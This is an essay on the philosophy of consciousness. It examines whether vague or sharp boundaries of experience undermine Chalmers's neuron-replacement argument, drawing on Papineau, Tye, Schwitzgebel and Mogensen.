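In humans, certain brain processes always occur together with certain functional states. We learned to use the word "conscious" by attending to ourselves, so we never had to decide whether it stands for the processes or the states. Schwitzgebel quotes Papineau's comparison with a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Later, a petroleum product that looked and worked just like whale oil came into use. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance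 that comes from whales. Probably nothing in the earlier use of the word settled which it meant.

Robot is like the petroleum product. He has the functional states that go with experience in humans, but not the neural processes. On Papineau's view, the question of whether he is conscious has no answer, and more research wouldn't supply one. According to *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of Papineau's earlier book on consciousness, not even an omniscient God could settle such cases.

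This differs from the indeterminacy that Schwitzgebel defends, because Robot isn't halfway along a scale. He clearly has the functional property and clearly lacks the neural one. If Papineau is right, the unsettled cases in the replacement series include the system at the end. Schwitzgebel doubts that our concept of consciousness is so undecided. He thinks that feeling a pinch, seeing a room and having a thought share an obvious property, and that "conscious" refers to that property, even if its edges are vague.

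Papineau's view also has a consequence that is hard to accept. According to the review, he places the vagueness in our concept, not in how things are for the cat or the octopus. He may mean that all the facts about the octopus are settled and only whether our word applies is open. But many people would still want to know whether the octopus feels pain, as with X6 in the shortened series, and Papineau has to say that this question is partly about our word.

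Chin is more optimistic. He argues that different groups of biologists can legitimately stipulate whichever of several competing definitions of a species suits their research. Scientists who study consciousness could do the same, and this would settle at least some borderline cases. Chin reports Block's objection that such a stipulation might not settle the question, because we could still ask whether the reclassified creature feels anything like what we feel. The objection seems strong in Dave's case, since it would hardly reassure him before the operation to hear how his surgeons had decided to use the word "conscious".

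### Tye's paradox

In his 2021 book, the philosopher Michael Tye claims that there are good arguments on both sides. If experience is physical, it must be vague, because complex physical properties are vague. But nobody can conceive of a borderline case of experience, so experience seems sharp. Tye has given up his earlier example of the listener and the fading sounds, because he now thinks that at the end she hears the silence, which is still an experience.

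To resolve the paradox, Tye divides consciousness into two elements. One is consciousness*, a property that every fundamental particle has and that is never vague. The other is representation. A state is conscious if it is conscious* and represents something in a way that can guide action and thought. A quark is conscious* but not conscious, because it doesn't represent anything. Brains that could represent things in this way evolved gradually, and some cases of such representation are borderline. But evolution never had to produce experience from nothing, because consciousness* was already everywhere. On this view, honeybees are conscious and box jellyfish aren't.

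Tye says that consciousness* transfers from particles to the states of a whole creature when the particles form the right kind of representation. He compares this to a play whose acts are all elegant. Whether the whole play is elegant depends on how the acts fit together.

In his review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau argued that Tye's solution brings back the problem. Tye admits that it can be vague whether particles form the right kind of representation. So if some unclear arrangement receives consciousness* and a nearly identical one doesn't, the difference is arbitrary, which is Tye's own objection to other theories. If he says instead that the transfer is sometimes vague, then consciousness* is sharp in quarks but not in people, and he has no sharp feature of our own minds to explain why our consciousness seems sharp to us.

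Tye's division has another weakness. He says the vagueness is in what a person experiences, and allows that a sensation could be a borderline case of pain. But such a sensation would presumably still feel one definite way, whether or not we called it pain.

In his blog post on the book, Schwitzgebel objects that Tye ends up accepting borderline cases without showing how we could conceive of one, although that difficulty was half of the original paradox. Tye replied in a comment that the cases he accepts are borderline only in what someone experiences, and that the other element is always either present or absent.

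Papineau thinks Tye should have given up the assumption that experience is sharp. Many people in the nineteenth century would have denied there could be borderline cases of life, because they thought living things contained a vital force. Our conviction that experience is sharp might come from a similar mistake, the belief that experience is something non-physical. Tye answers that if consciousness were like the vital force, nobody would ever have felt anything, which is absurd. But Papineau's suggestion compares consciousness to life, which is real even though the vital force is not.

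For the replacement series, Tye's view seems to imply that Robot is conscious. The particles in a chip are conscious*, just as those in a neuron are. On Tye's theory, what a state represents depends on which features of the world it tracks, so a different kind of cell that tracked red would give the same experience of red. Robot's chips respond to the uniforms as Dave's neurons did and guide the same actions. Every system in the series should therefore see the uniforms as bright red, as Chalmers says, and experience would neither fade nor vanish.

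But Tye faces a similar problem with a different series. In a comment on the blog post, P.D. Magnus imagines that some particles in deep space lack consciousness*, and that someone spills a box of them on him. They change places with electrons in his body. Replacing one or two electrons surely wouldn't end his experience, but it is unclear what would happen if 1,000, 10²³ or all of them were replaced. His behaviour would stay the same throughout, so Tye would have to choose between fading, sudden loss and borderline cases. Schwitzgebel suggests that Tye could say that one conscious* particle is enough for experience, or that the two kinds of particles repel each other, but finds these answers inelegant.

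### How the boundary could still be sharp

The argument from physical grounds shows that our descriptions of the brain are vague, not that the brain itself is. "About 40 cycles per second" has unclear cases, but every group of neurons has some definite pattern of activity. Similarly, we might say that a ticket machine accepts coins of "about the right weight", but whether it accepts a coin depends on the coin's exact weight. So a materialist could say that experience is both physical and sharp by identifying it with activity at between exactly 38.1 and 42.6 cycles per second, and defining "activity" and "neuron" just as exactly.

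It is hard to say what singles out this property. Activity between 38.1 and 42.61 cycles per second is a different property, and countless others are nearly the same. Every clear example of experience may have all of them, so we can't choose between them by pointing to our own experiences. Schwitzgebel raises a similar problem for the size of the workspace. If exactly one cut-off is the real boundary of consciousness, either something important changes there, which the evidence doesn't show, or nothing does, and we have no reason to care more about that cut-off than about its neighbours. An epistemicist can reply that the way we use the word "conscious" selects one of them, but then the boundary matters no more than the boundary of a heap.

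A dualist has a better answer. If experience is something beyond physical processes, and a law of nature links the two, that law can pick out an exact physical property whatever people mean by "conscious". There would then be a sharp line between having a headache and not having one. The law could use an exact quantity rather than something as loose as a workspace. Integrated information theory uses such a quantity, Φ, although it isn't a form of dualism.

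The law needn't contain a jump either. Suppose the strength of an experience is Q − 50 whenever some physical quantity Q is above 50, and zero otherwise. There is no experience when Q is 50, but there is one with a strength of 0.001 when Q is 50.001. A graph of this law has a corner but no gap, so experience could have a sharp beginning even though everything in evolution changed gradually. Some physical effects have thresholds of this kind. Light below a certain frequency knocks no electrons out of a metal, and above that frequency the energy of the fastest electrons rises steadily from zero.

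Physicists can explain that threshold with deeper laws, though, whereas the number 50 in a basic law about experience would have no explanation. The law would also be unlike the basic laws we know if Q were a complicated property of whole brains. And someone who accepts such a law has given up the naturalism that Schwitzgebel's argument assumes. Chalmers gave up that naturalism long ago. He already believes in basic laws that link experience to physical processes, so he can't rule out a sharp boundary just by pointing out that "brain", "neuron" and "workspace" are vague words.

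## Does vagueness or a sharp cut-off defeat the argument from neuron replacement?

Vagueness and sharp cut-offs both give Chalmers's opponents a way to resist the argument from neuron replacement, but neither refutes it. Mogensen argues that if it is vague where experience ends, nobody in the series has a dimmed experience, and it is not true of any particular swap that it ends Dave's. If there is an exact cut-off that nobody can know, one swap does end a vivid experience, but Mogensen compares this to handwriting that gets fainter down a page and keeps its meaning until it is gone. Both replies also assume that brain activity is conscious only as part of a larger whole, and he is much less confident of that assumption. Nobody seems to have published a detailed answer to his October 2025 article yet.

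### Experience as a pattern of brain activity

Mogensen argues on behalf of people who think that experience has to be biological. Water is liquid H2O, and another liquid that was just as clear and drinkable would not be water. Similarly, these people think consciousness is a particular organization of neural tissue, and the same organization in silicon would be something else. Mogensen doesn't try to prove this. Chalmers's argument is supposed to give them a reason to change their minds, and the question is whether they have a good answer to it.

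To make the theory specific, he borrows Dehaene's description of what happens in a conscious person's brain. Groups of neurons in distant areas synchronize and share information until they jointly represent a single scene. Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of this couldn't be conscious. Suppose that Dave's experience of the basketball game just is one such pattern of brain activity, N. A different experience, such as seeing tepid pink uniforms, would be a different pattern.

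When surgeons replace Dave's neurons, the overall pattern stays the same and only the material changes. So no system in the series has the pattern for tepid pink. If a system has any large-scale pattern of brain activity, that pattern is N. But as chips replace more of the neurons, it becomes less clear that N is a pattern of *brain* activity, because nothing fixes exactly how much of the active material has to be neural. Dave definitely has a pattern of brain activity, Robot definitely doesn't, and for Joe there is no fact of the matter. So it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience.

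Mogensen compares the series to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, while keeping its shape exactly the same. Partway through, it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze, and so whether it is a bronze of Aristotle. But at every stage it is definitely not a bronze of Plato, just as Joe definitely doesn't see pink.

This reply works only if "brain" refers to the material a brain is made of. In a 2024 working paper, an earlier version of the article, Mogensen explains that he means activity in tissue made of neurons, glial cells and the like, whatever job that tissue does. If "brain" meant anything that does a brain's job, Robot would clearly have one. The reply also suits someone who thinks that experience needs living tissue but not neurons in particular, because it is just as vague how much of a system has to be alive.

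### No swap to blame and nobody misled

If statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, then in none of the hundred billion pairs of neighbours in the series is it true that the first system has Dave's experience and the second lacks it. If statements can also be true to a degree, "this system has Dave's experience" becomes very slightly less true at each swap. The gradual decline is then in the truth of that statement, not in how bright the uniforms look.

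The series also contains no exception to the rule Chalmers uses against fading, that rational, attentive conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences correctly. The early systems see bright uniforms and say so, and the late ones have no experience to be wrong about. According to supervaluationism, Joe has Dave's vivid experience and describes it correctly on some sharpenings, and has no experience on the others. No sharpening makes him a conscious person who sees pink and calls it red. So it is false that Joe is conscious but wrong about how vivid his experience is, even though it is neither true nor false that he is conscious.

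Supervaluationists must still accept that some swap ends a vivid experience, though this isn't true of any particular swap. Mogensen acknowledges this and suggests that his comparison with handwriting may reassure readers who find it hard to accept. A degree theorist who uses Łukasiewicz's rules can avoid most of this commitment, because those rules make the claim that some swap ends a vivid experience only about half true in a long series.

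### Joe still insists that he is conscious

If you ask Joe whether he is conscious, he will answer "Of course" and complain about his headache. Mogensen gives two reasons not to worry that this revives Chalmers's objection, even though Joe is sure of something that isn't determinately true. First, anyone who thinks that Robot has no experience already accepts that a system can wrongly insist that it is conscious. Second, Chalmers presents his rule as a generalization from cases we know, but we know of no undisputed borderline cases, so the rule gives us no evidence about how accurate a borderline conscious being's claims would be.

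These answers seem right, but a small version of the problem remains. When Joe says "I am conscious", his statement is neither true nor false, but if he says "I am *definitely* conscious", his statement is false. On the sharpenings where Joe has experience, he is therefore conscious but has a false belief about himself. However, he is mistaken about whether his case is borderline, a question Dave has never had to consider either. On those same sharpenings, he is right about the colour of the uniforms and the throbbing of his head. Chalmers's Joe was wrong about what he saw, heard and felt, which is much harder to believe.

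*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* also gives a reason to doubt that Joe's testimony should count for much. Schwitzgebel points out that Chalmers's argument is meant for people who haven't decided whether Robot is conscious. They can't take Robot's word for it, or they wouldn't need the argument. Presumably they shouldn't trust a system one neuron away from Robot either. We could extend our trust in Dave down the series, or our distrust of Robot up it. Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to prefer one direction, or to stop at any particular place.

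A post on the blog Vacchablogga adds that no evidence could show that Chalmers's rule applies to Joe. Everything we have observed about people's judgments also fits a narrower rule, that rational beings judge their experiences correctly if they have always been made of what humans are made of. Replacing someone's neurons wouldn't help us choose between the rules, because the person would say the same things whichever was true. Chalmers's rule is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it. But organizational invariance is also simpler than its rivals, so someone who relies on simplicity could argue for it directly, without the replacement series.

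Another oddity is harder to remove. If Joe's experience has faded, he has a mild twinge where Dave has a throbbing headache. On Mogensen's view, Joe has either the whole throbbing headache or nothing, and there is no fact about which. If Dave asks before the operation whether his head will still hurt halfway through, the surgeons can't answer "yes", "no" or "a little". Some people will find this harder to accept than the idea that Joe has a mild twinge and describes it wrongly. Many of the borderline cases that Schwitzgebel proposes, such as a person waking from dreamless sleep, involve the edges of a very thin experience, whereas Joe's case is unsettled between a vivid experience, such as hearing a roaring crowd, and no experience at all.

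### A sentence that gets fainter

Epistemicists think "brain activity" has an exact boundary that we can't find. On their view, some system in the series is the last with the pattern N. If experience is that pattern, this system is also the last with Dave's vivid experience, and the next has none. Mogensen thinks a biological theorist can accept this sudden loss without embarrassment.

He asks us to imagine writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over down a page, pressing a little less hard each time. Although the writing gets fainter, even the faintest legible sentence describes the socks as exactly as bright as the first sentence does. At some point, pressing slightly less hard leaves no sentence at all, and the whole description disappears at once.

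The example depends on a distinction between a content and its vehicle. The content of a written sentence is its meaning, and the vehicle is the marks on paper that carry that meaning. Experiences have contents too. If part of a player's jersey is a yellow triangle, Dave's experience represents something yellow and triangular, but the experience itself is presumably neither. So Mogensen suggests that the vehicle of Dave's experience might degrade as the surgeons work, while its content stays the same until the vehicle can no longer carry it. Until then, every system would see the uniforms as bright red.

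Mogensen also needs to explain why these systems wouldn't notice that something was wrong with their experience. He relies on an idea that goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1903. If you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you find yourself attending to the blue of the sky, and you don't seem to find a second, mental blue. Some philosophers conclude that we can never directly notice any feature of an experience except what it represents. Mogensen assumes only that doing so is rare or difficult, a weaker claim called weak transparency.

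If weak transparency is true, Joe can be bafflingly wrong about his experience only if he is wrong about what it represents. But his experience represents the same bright uniforms and loud crowd as Dave's, and he describes them correctly. If only the vehicle has changed, it is no surprise that he doesn't notice, because the rest of us hardly ever notice the vehicles of our experiences either.

The comparison also helps someone who thinks experience is sharp. On an epistemicist view, "brain activity" always applies to the same things as some exact description, even though nobody could write that description down. Mogensen points out that "conscious" could therefore be an exact term and still apply wherever the right kind of brain activity occurs. He prefers this way of allowing for sudden loss to the bifurcation model because he thinks we already have good reason to believe experiences have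 contents and vehicles.

### Does the pencil comparison assume what it has to show?

The chips send exactly the signals that the neurons sent, so the pattern is no fainter in Robot than in Dave. A closer comparison would be replacing the graphite in one sentence with ink, speck by speck. The sentence would end up in a different material, but it would still mean that Teru's socks are bright yellow. Similarly, Aristotle's admirers still have a statue of him after they replace all the bronze. Chalmers can say that having an experience is like being a statue of Aristotle, while Mogensen's biological theorist says that it is like being a bronze. Neither comparison helps us decide which of them is right.

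But Mogensen doesn't need to rely on the comparison here. Chalmers's argument starts by supposing that Robot has no experience because he is made of silicon. If that is true, replacing a neuron with a chip does degrade the vehicle of Dave's experience, however well the chip works. Mogensen can use this supposition too, and he needs to show only that a sudden loss of experience wouldn't be absurd if the supposition were true.

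The comparison does less to make the size of the loss acceptable. When the last legible sentence becomes an illegible smudge, the page hardly changes. The sentence described something bright, but nothing on the page was ever bright. Whether a smudge is still a sentence also depends partly on readers and on what we count as writing. When Dave's experience ends, something that was bright and loud for him is gone, and this doesn't seem to depend on what anyone counts as an experience.

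Mogensen could answer that looking bright to Dave is just being represented as bright by his experience. He notes that Chalmers himself has identified the felt qualities of experience with representational properties. But a pencilled sentence can represent socks as bright without feeling like anything, so conscious representation must involve more than having content. Chalmers can therefore accept that feeling is tied to representation and still ask why changing a few molecules should remove this extra element. The pencil example shows that a tiny change in marks on paper can greatly change what they mean. Whether a tiny change in the brain can change feeling as much depends on whether feeling is related to the brain as meaning is related to the marks, which Chalmers denies.

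### What if the surgeons start with vision?

So far, the order in which the surgeons replace the neurons hasn't mattered. Suppose they first replace all the neurons that encode visual information, and that Joe is the resulting system. The neurons that encode the noise of the crowd, the smell of junk food and the headache are still in place and working normally. If experience is brain activity, it is natural to think that Joe hears, smells and feels pain as Dave does but sees nothing.

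Joe would then be definitely conscious and definitely without visual experience, while still praising the bright uniforms. Chalmers finds this kind of mistake too implausible to believe, and Mogensen accepts that the argument would be as strong as ever. Mogensen mentions the blind patients who insist that they can see, but Chalmers has an answer to that comparison, so Mogensen needs a better reply.

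He replies with a claim he calls neural holism. The neurons that encode the noise of the crowd produce an experience of noise only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity, which combines information from many areas into one representation. In Joe, that pattern includes the silicon visual areas, so he never hears the crowd without seeing the game. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has all of Dave's experience, including the sight of the uniforms. If it doesn't, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether it counts, it is indeterminate whether he has any part of Dave's experience.

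This may seem to imply, absurdly, that people who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex also have no experience. Mogensen replies that the large pattern in a blind person's brain contains no visual information and is entirely neural, so there is no question that it is brain activity. The pattern in Joe's head does contain visual information, and part of it is silicon, which raises the question of whether it is brain activity.

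### The argument for holism

Mogensen derives neural holism from phenomenal holism. At any moment, Dave has one total experience that includes the sights, the sounds and the headache. Phenomenal holists think this total experience is basic, and that each part is conscious only because it belongs to some total experience. They can allow that the same headache might continue while the rest of Dave's experience changes. Mogensen compares this to a sound wave that passes from air into water. The wave survives, but at every moment it is only a disturbance in whatever it is passing through.

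The next step is to identify a total experience with a large pattern of brain activity, and each part of the experience with a part of that pattern. Someone who thinks experience is biological would probably accept this anyway. If the parts of a total experience are conscious only because they belong to it, then the parts of the brain pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole pattern, as neural holism claims.

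The main reason to believe phenomenal holism is that it explains the unity of consciousness. Dave experiences noise and pain together, as parts of one experience, rather than as separate experiences that happen to occur at the same time. This is what we should expect if the parts are conscious only as parts of a whole. Holism also fits the global workspace theory. Chalmers accepts holism too, with some reservations, so it is awkward for him to use the vision-first case against Mogensen.

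In the 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need for this assumption the "greatest weakness" of his response. He said he was confident that consciousness is vague but went "back and forth" on whether he believed in this kind of holism. He needs holism only for minds that can accurately report what they experience. Some patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres may have more than one stream of experience, which would be a counterexample to holism about all minds. But these patients also lose access to parts of their own experience. In a well-known case, a patient's left hand chose a picture of a snow shovel to go with a snow scene that only one side of his brain had received, and he couldn't mention the scene when he explained the choice.

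Even if phenomenal holism is true, the argument about vision has a gap. Holism implies that Joe's hearing is conscious only if it belongs to some conscious whole, but it leaves open which whole. When the surgeons have replaced all the visual neurons, the remaining neurons still exchange signals and combine sounds, smells and pain. They might form a smaller, entirely neural whole that has its own experience, without sight. Joe would then be conscious but blind again, and integrated information theory allows something like this.

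Mogensen can reply that the remaining neurons don't count as a whole while they belong to a larger network that does the combining. Something like this must be true of ordinary brains, since Dave's non-visual neurons also exchange signals with each other, and hardly anyone thinks they have a second, blind experience alongside his. But Dave's larger network is conscious, whereas the reply requires Joe's larger network to prevent the smaller one from being conscious even if the larger one isn't conscious itself. This is a stronger claim than holism, and the unity of consciousness doesn't seem to support it, since Joe's sounds, smells and pain could be unified with each other without any visual experience.

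### What if visual experience is local?

Some neuroscientists deny that experience is a single brain-wide pattern. Victor Lamme thinks visual experience can come from feedback within areas at the back of the brain, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. Experience would then consist of several streams that are each conscious on their own. If the surgeons replaced the visual neurons first, they would remove Joe's sight and leave his hearing, so the biological theorist couldn't use holism to answer the argument.

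According to Mogensen, this wouldn't help Chalmers either. If activity at the back of the brain can be conscious by itself, it can be conscious when it isn't available for report. Healthy people's judgments could then fail to match their experience, which would cast doubt on Chalmers's rule about accurate judgment. Block, perhaps the best-known defender of a biological theory, accepts a view much like Lamme's and rejects the rule. So if Chalmers accepts holism, he faces the reply about borderline cases, and if he rejects it because vision is local, he loses support for his objection to Joe.

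The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. Local theories suggest that people have experiences they can't report, such as details of a scene that they glimpse and immediately forget. Joe, by contrast, confidently reports vivid experiences that he doesn't have, even with full attention. Someone who accepts a local theory of vision could still believe that people make this kind of mistake only when something in their brains is malfunctioning. Chalmers could also reject holism for reasons unrelated to where vision happens, as the philosopher Geoffrey Lee did in 2014. Mogensen thinks his own version escapes Lee's objections, but he allows that there may be a way out of his dilemma.

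### Can Chalmers assume that experience is sharp?

The reply about borderline cases fails if there can't be any, as Simon and Antony argue. Mogensen thinks it is "close to question-begging" to assume that there can't be any when arguing against a biological theory. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks that experience *is* brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases. An argument that assumes there are none therefore rules out the most natural form of that theory from the start.

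This complaint is a little too strong. Any valid argument against a theory has a premise that the theory's supporters have to reject, and as the post on Vacchablogga remarks of another premise, any valid argument looks question-begging if you stare at it long enough. A premise begs the question if there is no reason to accept it apart from the conclusion. People believe that experience is sharp because they can't conceive of a borderline case, or because they accept Simon's argument about zombies, and neither reason has anything to do with silicon.

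Assuming that experience has no borderline cases weakens Chalmers's argument considerably. He introduced the replacement series to get beyond a clash of intuitions. If the series proves something only for people who already find borderline experience impossible, it relies on another disputed intuition. The assumption also creates a problem for most theories on his side of the debate, since "workspace" and "feedback" are as vague as "brain". Chalmers can avoid this problem by appealing to a basic law that uses some exact functional quantity, but he hasn't said what that quantity is.

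### Denying that Robot is conscious if experience is sharp

If experience is sharp and Robot has none, then there is an exact last conscious system in the series. It also follows that either some system has about half of Dave's vividness, or some swap removes more than a tenth of it at once. To see why, let Dave's vividness be 1 and Robot's 0, and suppose that no swap removes more than 0.1. The first system at or below 0.55 must then be above 0.45, because the system before it was above 0.55.

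If there is a half-faded system, you have to reject Chalmers's rule about accurate judgment, as Block and Schwitzgebel do. The post on Vacchablogga argues that if the wrong material can make a rational being misjudge its own experience, you need a reason to think that neurons aren't such a material. Evolution doesn't provide one, because a creature that misjudged its experiences would have as many offspring as a functionally identical creature that judged them correctly.

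If a swap causes a large drop in experience, you have to say why the drop happens there. Someone who identifies experience with brain activity can adopt the epistemicist view and Mogensen's comparison with handwriting, or pick one exact kind of activity and try to explain what is special about it. Someone who thinks that experience is something beyond the physical needs a basic law of nature that treats neurons differently from chips. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blog post about a neuroscientist who thinks that only living things are conscious, argues that we should expect basic laws linking the physical world to experience to be elegant, but that laws depending on the messy details of biology wouldn't be. A law about neurons would have to specify exactly what a neuron is, although neurons vary enormously and evolved from other cells.

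The messiness counts equally against a law on which experience fades as neurons disappear, so it is no reason to prefer fading to a sudden loss. It does give dualists who believe in psychophysical laws, including Chalmers, a reason to doubt that Robot lacks experience, and that reason does not depend on the replacement series.

### What each view of vagueness does to the argument

The table assumes that Robot has no experience. The first three rows also assume that experience is a pattern of brain activity and that Mogensen's holism is true.

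| View | What happens between Dave and Robot | What Chalmers still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| **Epistemicism** | One swap ends Dave's vivid experience, and nobody can know which. | That so large a loss is unbelievable, and not only that its location looks arbitrary. |
| **Supervaluationism** | It is true that some swap ends a vivid experience, but not true of any particular swap. | That this is as hard to believe as a loss at one definite swap. |
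| **Degree theory, with Łukasiewicz's rules** | "This system has Dave's experience" gradually becomes less true. | That experience must either fade or vanish suddenly, which is only about half true on these rules. |
| **Experience is sharp** | There is an exact last conscious system, with either a faint or a vivid experience. | Only what he argued originally, that a mistaken Joe and a large drop are both incredible. |

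These views affect how strongly the replacement series supports the belief that Robot has experience, but none of them gives us a reason to believe that he lacks it. In the working paper, Mogensen said that he had certainly not refuted Chalmers, but that we should be less confident that anyone could build a conscious AI system. He left open how much less. The conclusion of the published article doesn't repeat this point about AI.

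Someone who finds the replacement argument unconvincing may still accept its conclusion for other reasons. Schwitzgebel imagines that the universe contains many intelligent species with bodies and brains very unlike ours. He thinks it unlikely that humans would happen to be among the few made of the right material to be conscious. If he is right, experience probably doesn't require neurons, whatever we conclude about Joe.

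### Series in which function declines

People who think that experience depends on function also have to say where experience ends. Chalmers mentions that experience fades in two ordinary cases, when we fall asleep and as we go back through evolution from people to trilobites, extinct sea creatures. He says function declines along with experience in both cases. Dogs, for example, experience colour less richly than we do, but they are also worse at telling colours apart.

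For comparison with the replacement series, suppose that surgeons remove Dave's neurons one at a time and put nothing in their place. This removal ends with an empty skull, so nearly everyone, including Chalmers, would agree that Dave's experience ends at some point. As his experience gets poorer, he loses the ability to describe the game, and eventually he can't speak. He needn't be a rational person who is wrong about everything he experiences. He may sometimes misjudge his condition, but his brain is then damaged, and Chalmers's rule covers only people whose minds are working properly.

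A large drop in experience is also easier to accept in this series. If removing one neuron stopped activity from spreading across Dave's brain, he might lose a rich experience, but he would lose his abilities at the same moment. In the replacement series, only the experience would change abruptly. So functionalists can reject both a half-faded Joe and an unexplained large drop without believing that empty skulls are conscious.

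Those who accept organizational invariance can't avoid the question of an exact boundary in the same way, because the principle doesn't say how different an organization has to be before there is no experience. Imagine a row of Robots whose chips are less and less reliable, from one that copies Dave's neurons perfectly to one whose chips fire at random. If the first is conscious and the last isn't, either there is an exact amount of unreliability at which experience ends, or some of the Robots are borderline cases. Mogensen's biological theorist faces the same question about the proportion of living neurons.

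A functionalist who accepts borderline cases of experience can treat "organized in the right way" as vague, just as the biological theorist treats "brain" as vague. A functionalist who thinks experience is sharp needs a threshold. It might lie between a faint glimmer of experience and none, so Chalmers's complaint about losing a rich experience in one step wouldn't apply. But his complaint that the threshold's exact place is arbitrary would still apply, so he can't use it only against biological theories. He considers avoiding thresholds by allowing that even systems as simple as thermostats have experience. A functionalist who finds this unbelievable but still thinks experience is sharp has to accept that at least one of our ancestors had a glimmer of experience though neither of its parents ever had any.
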